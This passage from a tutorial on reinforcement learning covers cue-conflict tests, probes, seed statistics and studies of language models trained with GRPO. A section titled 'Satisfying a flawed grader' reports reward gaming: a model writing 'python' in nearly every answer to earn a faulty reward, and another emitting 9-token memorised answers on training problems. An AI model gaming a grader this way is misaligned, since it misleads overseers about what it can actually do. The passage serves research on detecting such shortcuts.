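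Training a network to find more of these tactics can make it a worse player. Miłosz and colleagues trained the newer network on puzzle solutions alone, and its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.85 to 96.80 per cent. But its rating fell by 258 points, and it scored about 22 per cent against the original network. They think this happened because the training positions were unlike those in the network's own games, so we can't attribute the whole loss to reduced caution. Their self-play training raised puzzle accuracy to about 94.9 per cent with no loss of playing strength, so the network could learn to find at least some of the missed tactics without playing worse.

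On this evidence, the preference looks like a sensible default that the network overrides too rarely. A better test would use pairs of positions in which the same sacrifice looks equally dangerous but wins in only one. Jenner and colleagues' method of altering positions could produce these pairs. If the late layers lowered the sacrifice's probability much more where it fails, they would be balancing caution against the result of the look-ahead. An equal reduction in both positions would mean they were responding only to how dangerous the sacrifice looks.

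## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Further self-play corrected some of the chess network's near misses, but none of the mistakes where it had given the right move a very low probability. A similar question about what reinforcement learning can add applies to language models, which have already learned from an enormous amount of text before it begins. Reinforcement learning might build new representations, strengthen existing ones, or only change which ones the model uses, and any of these could raise the model's score.

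Here the policy is the language model. It observes the text so far, and its action is to write the next token, which is a word or part of one. The reward usually comes from a program that checks the final answer to a problem. Most of the researchers below used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO without a value estimate. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets an advantage,

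A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of 16 answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The rewarded answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the rewarded answers more probable and those in the others less probable. If all 16 answers receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

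### Imitation and reinforcement on altered tasks

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared reinforcement learning with imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which reads text and images, by imitation. They then continued with either more imitation or reinforcement learning with PPO, using the same amount of computation for each.

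In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The prompt stated the current rule each time. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass directions in training and terms like "slightly left" in the test. Two further tests changed only what the model saw, from black cards to red ones and from New York to cities around the world. These are the scores on the altered tasks, in per cent:

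| Task | What changed | Before | After more imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | Card values | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | Card values | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets, as text | Direction terms | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets, as images | Direction terms | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards, as images | Colour of the suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets, as images | City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

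Under the original rules, models trained by imitation did much worse than models trained by reinforcement learning only in the card game with images, where they never scored much above 30 per cent. In the other tasks, the models trained by imitation learned the training version but failed when it changed.

Changing the card values works like a cue-conflict test. In training, a model could get K's value of 10 from either the letter itself or the rule in the prompt, but in the test the rule gives K a different value. Reinforcement learning didn't always correct a reliance on the old rule. When Chu and colleagues applied it to a navigation model that had already been trained too long by imitation, the model kept following the training rule.

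The gains on new direction terms are less impressive than they look, because the scores count single steps. A model that gets 45 per cent of steps right would complete a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts. Reinforcement also differed from imitation in more than the reward, because the model could try again after feedback from the checker. Reinforcement improved the score on the altered card game by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts per problem, but by only 0.48 points when it had one. Imitation still generalised poorly even when its training examples included feedback. Chu and colleagues also penalised the model during reinforcement for misreading a card or landmark, so its better results on red cards and in new cities did not come from rewarding final answers alone.

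### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that a language model's score can rise even when the reward has nothing to do with the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Its score rose by these amounts:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
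|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to improve models from the Llama and OLMo families, whose scores hardly changed or fell. On AIME 2025, a set of problems written after Qwen's training data ended, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

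Part of the explanation is that Qwen already wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. Training with rewards set by coin toss raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the score to about 60 per cent, accounting for roughly half the gain. Making Qwen begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any further training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

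Rewards for correct answers did something more. The model's use of code rose at first, then declined as its answers in ordinary language improved.

It is still unclear how rewarding answers by coin toss could favour the habit, since every answer then has an average advantage of zero. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, which stops training from pushing a token's probability more than about 20 per cent above its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can therefore gain up to 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. This could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

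Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their experiments, clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens, and Qwen often improved without it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction from clipping. But under random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so a small, consistent bias from clipping could still matter over hundreds of steps. Shao and colleagues found that results without clipping varied greatly between seeds, which may explain some of the disagreement.

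Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit most from random rewards. As evidence, they report that a Llama model trained on a stronger model's solutions rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 before its training became unstable. Their mathematical account helps to explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve. If n of G answers are correct, an accurate grader gives the correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards reduce this total by the same amount on average, so they do not favour the correct answers. With 12 correct answers out of 16, the total is 3 under an accurate grader and averages zero under random rewards.

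Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6 per cent of problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. Neither model could do this for any of the problems released later. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its score, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made it worse.

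They also found that the standard chat format lowered Qwen's initial score. Much of its apparent gain on MATH-500 only returned it to the score it had without that format.

The evidence that Qwen had seen the problems is strong, but it doesn't prove that random rewards worked by retrieving memorised answers. The new arithmetic problems are not only new but also of a different kind from those in MATH-500, so Qwen's habits may have been less useful there. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the retrieval of answers to particular layers, but it counts every problem that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as memorised, which assumes part of the conclusion. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes the question as still open.

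### New abilities or easier sampling

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. It uses pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

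An invented example shows why the choice of k matters. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time. Reinforcement raises the first figure to 90 per cent and reduces the second to zero:

| Attempts (k) | Average pass@k before | Average pass@k after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the original models with one attempt per problem, but worse when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher with 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. They conclude that reinforcement learning made existing solutions easier to sample and even narrowed the range of problems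 the model could solve. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, improved the results at every number of attempts.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers read the working for the hardest problems the models solved. On a set of school-level problems, the original model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. Programming problems provide a further check, because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by chance.

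But pass@k is a generous measure of ability. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't recognise it, and the model may have to learn something to produce it reliably. Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results also suggest a less restrictive conclusion, since Qwen did better after training with correct rewards than the original model did with 16 attempts at each problem. This doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues' findings, because the original might have caught up if given several hundred attempts.

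Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites 2026 work by Morris and colleagues to support the view that reinforcement learning mainly activates or rearranges what the model already has. Yue and colleagues attribute their result to current methods and leave open whether much longer training would change it.

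### Following features through training

None of these studies of scores shows what changes inside the model. In September 2026, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity down into many simpler features, of which only a few are active at once. Separate autoencoders would number their features differently, so Du and colleagues trained a single one on activity from the original model and all its later versions. It had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time. For each feature, they measured

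drift = average activity after training − average activity before

In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, only about ten features changed substantially over 600 training steps of GRPO. The features that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. Those that weakened responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The feature for arithmetic symbols rose by 0.47 in one run and 0.81 in another, while the one for objects and units fell by 0.29 and 0.38. These sizes are uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives 0.060 as the largest drift in the same layer. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

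To see whether these features affected behaviour, Du and colleagues added the strengthened ones to the activity of the original model. They counted correct answers in two ways, because the reward required the answer to be in a particular format. The results are percentages:

| Model | Correct and in the right format | Correct in any format | Used the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
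| Original with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After reinforcement | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of reinforcement learning, while adding random directions did not. However, most of the improvement was in formatting. The original model could already solve over a quarter of the problems, but it usually failed to give answers in the format the grader required.

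Longer training produced a larger gain. After 2,000 further steps, 40.8 per cent of answers were correct regardless of format, compared with 30.0 per cent for the original model in that test. Du and colleagues also identified a set of features involved in arithmetic. Removing them from a trained model reduced its accuracy on school-level problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing formatting features had little effect. But strengthening the arithmetic features in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that reinforcement learning had added. The trained model therefore uses these features, but strengthening them doesn't fully explain its improvement.

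Two further tests suggest that the original model already had much of the ability it needed. Du and colleagues tested the original version of a Qwen mathematics model on 29 school-level problems that the model had solved only after reinforcement learning, and it solved all of them within 64 attempts. In the other test, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's score on such problems from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent it reached after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, however, the examples raised the score from 36.0 to only 45.2 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4 per cent.

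Better formatting can't explain every gain from reinforcement learning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports four training runs in which reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6 per cent of answers to between 19.6 and 21.6 per cent. Only 1.8 per cent of the original model's answers were correct but badly formatted, so fixing the formatting could not have helped much. The run trained on open-ended conversation improved almost as much as the one trained on mathematics, which suggests that the gain did not depend on learning new mathematics from the reward.

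### Satisfying a flawed grader

A grader can create a shortcut if it rewards something easier than solving the problem. Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case by rewarding every answer that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing code in more than 99 per cent of its answers. The researchers detected the shortcut by counting the word. Separate tests on MATH-500 showed a difference between models that a reward curve alone would not have revealed. Accuracy rose in the Qwen mathematics models, whose answers were more often correct when they used code, but improved little in other models.

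The model must also produce the shortcut by chance before it can learn to use it. If none of the answers in a group contains "python", all of them earn zero and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* likewise concludes that a model can't exploit a faulty reward if it is too weak to produce whatever triggers that reward.

Du and colleagues found a less obvious case in a heavily trained model. On its training problems, its responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because it had learned to answer without showing any working. The grader checked that the answers were correct, so the model may have memorised them. On new problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features remained active. This comparison showed that the habit was tied to the training problems, whereas the short responses alone might have suggested that the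 model had lost its ability to reason.

### What the model had already seen

These studies use several designs from research on games. Chu and colleagues changed rules and appearances, Wu and colleagues generated new problems as Procgen generates new levels, and Du and colleagues edited activity to see whether behaviour changed. But the researchers had no control over the model's earlier training. Koch and colleagues built their own game levels, so they knew that the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Nobody running the language-model experiments could say as precisely what Qwen had been trained on.

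It is hard to tell whether a language model learned an ability during reinforcement learning or already had it. An Atari network starts with random weights, so any skill it later shows must come from reinforcement learning. A language model may have already learned the skill from text, and sampling from the model before reinforcement learning can reveal this only if the skill appears often enough. Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from an earlier stage of training after learning a new goal, and a language model's earlier stage is much larger.

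A better experiment would train a language model from scratch on text chosen to exclude every example of one method for solving a problem. If the model acquired that method during reinforcement learning, and had never produced it in a very large number of attempts beforehand, the method would be new. An alternative that would need less computation is to use OLMo, whose training data are public, and search those data for a method that seemed to emerge during reinforcement learning.

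## A complete test, worked through on one agent

Each method leaves some explanation open, so a convincing test combines several methods planned together. The agent and results in the following example are invented.

The agent sees a small room from above and starts in the centre. It has to pick up a key and carry it to a door, which earns a reward of 1. The inner walls and the door's place differ from level to level. In every training level, however, the key is yellow and lies next to the left wall, though not always in the same row. Nothing else in the room is yellow. After training, the agent opens the door in 97 per cent of the training levels. At least three policies could explain this:

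- Key: it goes to the key, whatever the key's colour and place.
- Colour: it goes to whatever is yellow.
- Position: it goes to the left wall and walks along it until it has picked up a key.

### What each hypothesis predicts

We can plan five tests. The first uses held-out levels. The second uses a simplified level with no inner walls, where the yellow key lies two squares to the right of the agent's start. The third is a cue-conflict test, with a blue key by the right wall, a useless yellow ball by the top wall, and nothing by the left wall. All three places are equally far from the start.

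In the fourth test, we train a linear probe on the agent's activity to predict which half of the room the key is in. The key and the ball have random colours and lie on random sides in these levels, so the probe can't succeed by finding something yellow. In the fifth test, we place only a yellow key in the room and edit the agent's activity along the probe's direction so that it indicates the wrong half.

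| Test | Key | Colour | Position | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels | Opens the door | Opens the door | Opens the door | Nothing |
| Simplified level | Takes the key at once | Takes the key at once | Walks away to the left wall | Position from the other two |
| Cue conflict | Goes to the blue key | Goes to the yellow ball | Goes to the left wall | All three |
| Probe for the key's side | Succeeds | Either | Either | A failure counts against "key" |
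| Edit along the probe's direction | Turns to the indicated side | Same as a random edit | Same as a random edit | Key from the other two |

The probe can provide evidence against the key hypothesis but little evidence for it, because an agent that follows yellow may still represent where the key is. We can't use the simplified level to distinguish following the key from following its colour, but if the agent fails there, difficulty can't explain the failure, just as it couldn't in the Atari games that Delfosse and colleagues simplified.

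### Fixing the predictions in advance

We should write down the table, the number of agents and episodes, and the thresholds for a positive result before running anything, because someone who has already seen the results can usually interpret them to suit their favourite hypothesis. Here, we count a place as the agent's target if the agent reaches it first in at least 80 of 100 conflict episodes. We count the edit as effective if it turns the agent more often than all 20 random edits of the same size. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, it would rank first of the 21 only about 5 per cent of the time.

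*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) followed this procedure with agents that search a small grid world for a red ball. The plan required one type of agent to beat another by at least 15 percentage points on 64 new maps, which stayed sealed until the analysis was fixed. The gap was 3.3 points and statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.041), but the study reports the hypothesis as unsupported. Without the threshold, the same result could easily have been presented as a success.

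### An agent that passes until the cues conflict

Suppose we run the tests on three agents trained in the same way from different seeds. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out levels: opens the door | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| Simplified level: takes the key at once | 95 | 96 | 97 |
| Cue conflict: blue key first | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Cue conflict: yellow ball first | 88 | 84 | 2 |
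| Probe: right about the key's side | 62 | 93 | 95 |
| Same probe on an untrained network | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| Edit along the probe's direction: turns | – | 7 | 81 |
| Most effective of 20 random edits: turns | – | 8 | 11 |

The conflict test shows that agent A follows the color yellow rather than fetching keys. The first two tests don't reveal this, because the agent handles new levels and takes a key far from the left wall, as it would if it had learned to fetch keys.

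The probe could have supported the wrong conclusion if we had trained it on levels where the key was the only yellow object. It could have scored almost 100 per cent on agent A by reading which side the yellow object was on. Editing the agent's activations along the probe's direction would also have turned the agent, because agent A does use that information. Both results, like the high held-out score, would have been consistent with a representation of the key that agent A doesn't have. The levels used for the probe must separate the cues just as the conflict test does.

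We still need to rule out other reasons for agent A's behaviour in the conflict test:

- It may have lost its way. We compare its route with the shortest one and with random play. If it reaches the ball in 9 steps when the shortest route takes 8 and random play takes 140, it can still navigate.
- The new objects may have confused it. We add a blue ball to ordinary levels and check that it still opens the door.
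- It may have reached a place by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured this by testing an agent with an invisible object. If agent A crosses the square of an invisible key in 7 of 100 episodes on its way to the ball, its 8 visits to the blue key are no sign that it wants keys.
- The level may be too hard for this kind of network. We train a new agent on the conflict levels and check that it learns to open the door. Witty and colleagues used the same control in Amidar.

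### A key that is encoded but not used

Agent B behaves almost exactly like agent A, but its network encodes which side the key is on. The probe is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent on an untrained network of the same design. We have to train and test the probe on different levels, because otherwise it could memorise where the key was in each level.

To find out whether agent B uses this information, we rewrite it. One method, from *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), is to push the probe's output to a chosen value. If h is the list of activations and p is the list of the probe's weights, the output is p·h, and the smallest change that moves it to a value α is

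h′ = h + ((α − p·h) / ‖p‖²) · p

Suppose positive outputs mean "right", p = (3, 4) and h = (−1, −0.5). The probe's output is −3 − 2 = −5, which means "left". To change this to +5, we add 10/25 of p, or (1.2, 1.6), which gives h′ = (0.2, 1.1). The edit has a length of 2, so each random edit must also have a length of 2.

The edit turns agent B in 7 per cent of episodes, and the most effective random edit turns it in 8 per cent, so by the rule we fixed in advance, the edit has no effect. The agent may be ignoring the key's side, or the edit may be too weak or in the wrong layer. We therefore need a positive control, such as an edit of the same size in the same layer that rewrites the side of the yellow object. If this turns agent B in 85 per cent of episodes, the method works and the agent is ignoring the key's side when it chooses where to go. It might still use that information for something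 else, such as avoiding obstacles.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes could read many facts about a puzzle from the activations, but removing the directions the probes found had either a weak effect or one comparable to removing random directions. By contrast, Allchin found that in seven agents trained with an extra task of predicting the hidden state, edits to that state changed the action as predicted in 32 to 68 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 per cent for random edits. This kind of edit can therefore show that an agent uses a variable.

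Agent C passes every test. For the variables we separated, this is the result we would expect from a general representation of the key.

### A cue missing from the list

The table compares only hypotheses that someone thought of, and the true explanation may not be among them. Reveron-Fonseca first compared agents with and without a memory. On a fixed set of test maps, the agents with a memory found the ball in 84.0 per cent of episodes and the others in 58.9 per cent. Each agent sees only a small area in front of it, so the obvious explanation for the gap was that the agents with a memory remembered what they had seen.

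But episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time, so it also helped to know how many steps had passed. These are the results on the sealed maps, after longer training:

| Agent | Success, per cent |
|---|---|
| With memory | 95.0 |
| With memory, erased at every step | 67.0 |
| With memory, erased at every step, but told the time | 91.5 |
| No memory, same size | 65.1 |
| No memory, same size, but told the time | 91.7 |

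Most of the advantage came from using the memory to track time. A probe could also decode the time from the memory, with an R² of 0.84. Probing the same networks before training already gave an R² of 0.52, because the contents of the memory drift as observations come in.

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes a cue that our invented agent might use. In Key2Door, the agent has to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. It observes its location and whether it has the key. In training it always starts near the key, so it can assume that it has the key whenever it is near the door. That assumption is correct 83 per cent of the time even if the agent moves at random, and over 99 per cent of the time if it usually takes the best action. Some of Suau's agents came to ignore whether they had the key, and did badly when they started next to the door without it.

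We can't tell from our five tests whether the agent responds to not holding the key or relies on its location, because they only measure where it goes first. To find out, we would need to add a row to the table and a test in which the agent starts beside the door without the key. An agent that responds to not holding the key should go to it, while one that relies on its location should try the door.

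### Seventy successes in 100 episodes

The three agents gave clear results, but suppose another agent goes to the blue key in 70 of 100 conflict episodes. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for this agent's true rate is

0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 100)

or 61.0 to 79.0 per cent. An interval of this kind should contain the true rate in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 data points it did so in only 92.5 per cent. It also breaks down at the extremes. If the agent succeeded 100 times out of 100, the interval would have no width at all.

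They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found the Wilson interval among the best for small yes-or-no samples. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96, it is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 70 out of 100, this gives 60.4 to 78.1 per cent, and for 100 out of 100, it gives 96.3 to 100 per cent. The agent with 70 therefore prefers the key to the other places but falls short of our threshold of 80.

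The calculation assumes that the 100 episodes are independent. If we had used 20 levels and run each five times, an agent that always did the same thing in the same level would have given us just 20 independent results. With 14 successes out of 20, the interval would be 48 to 85 per cent, so using 100 different levels is better.

### Ten seeds that disagree

Even a narrow interval of this kind describes only one trained network. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares a trained agent to a single rat and the algorithm to the rat's subspecies. If we test one rat in a maze 100 times, we learn only about that rat. To find out what a training method usually produces, we need to train many agents and count each training run as one observation.

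Suppose we train ten agents that differ only in their seed, including A, B and C, and test each in 100 conflict episodes. They go to the blue key in 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 22, 12 and 8 of them. The total is 700 out of 1,000, so the average is again 70 per cent. The interval depends on what we count:

| What we treat as one observation | What the interval is for | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
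| An episode (1,000) | Average rate | 67 to 73 per cent |
| An agent (10) | Average rate | 42 to 98 per cent |
| An agent (10) | Share of agents that go for the key | 40 to 89 per cent |

The first interval is wrong because it treats 100 episodes from one network as if they came from 100 networks. Krishnamachari (2026) calls this pseudoreplication in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, and recommends summarising each run by one number and calculating the interval from those numbers. The second row uses this method. The ten scores have a standard deviation of 38.8, so the margin is 2.262 × 38.8 / √10 = 27.8 points, where 2.262 replaces 1.96 because there are only ten scores. Running more episodes would hardly narrow the interval, because chance variation within the 100 episodes accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variance between these agents.

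The second interval is valid in principle but misleading, because none of the agents has a rate anywhere near 70 per cent. Adding the standard deviation doesn't help, because the resulting range, 31 to 109 per cent, includes impossible values and leaves out all three agents that ignored the key. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem in real results. In one control task, 30 of 100 PPO runs failed, and those runs fell outside one standard deviation of the mean. They recommend reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles and showing individual runs.

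With only ten agents, we can list all the scores. Seven agents went for the key, two went for the yellow ball, and one leaned towards the ball without reaching the threshold. On this evidence, between 40 and 89 per cent of new training runs would produce an agent that goes for the key (third row of the table). We should also run the probe and the edit on all ten agents. If we reported those results only for agent C, readers would think that the training method reliably teaches agents to use the key.

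When we sort agents into types, an agent near the threshold can change type by luck. Reveron-Fonseca classified agents by whether they had "acquired" the task, and the classification changed for 8 of 30 agents when the same saved networks were tested again. Seven of our agents are well above 80, but we should retest the one that leaned towards the ball on new levels.

Ten seeds is a reasonable minimum for a test like this. Krishnamachari also suggests at least 10, and considers 30 comfortable. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, recommends at least 5, or 20 to 50 for stronger claims, and found that 38 of 66 papers didn't discuss repeated runs. Using very few seeds can give false confidence. In two tasks in *CRAX* (2026), the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20, because the first few runs happened to agree. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues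 (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the runs. These worked well with 10 runs per game but were too narrow with 3, and even the result for 10 came from pooling 26 games.

The number of seed pairs needed also depends on the size of the difference we want to detect. In Reveron-Fonseca's task, comparing two types of agent needed 3 pairs to detect a 20-point gap in success, 11 for a 10-point gap and 43 for a 5-point gap.

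Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks. If all ten of our agents had gone for the key, the Wilson interval for the share of new training runs that would do the same would still be 72 to 100 per cent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the interval this way, and 50 successes out of 50 seeds give 92.9 to 100 per cent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one unusual agent in 512, and a sample of ten of those agents would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including it.
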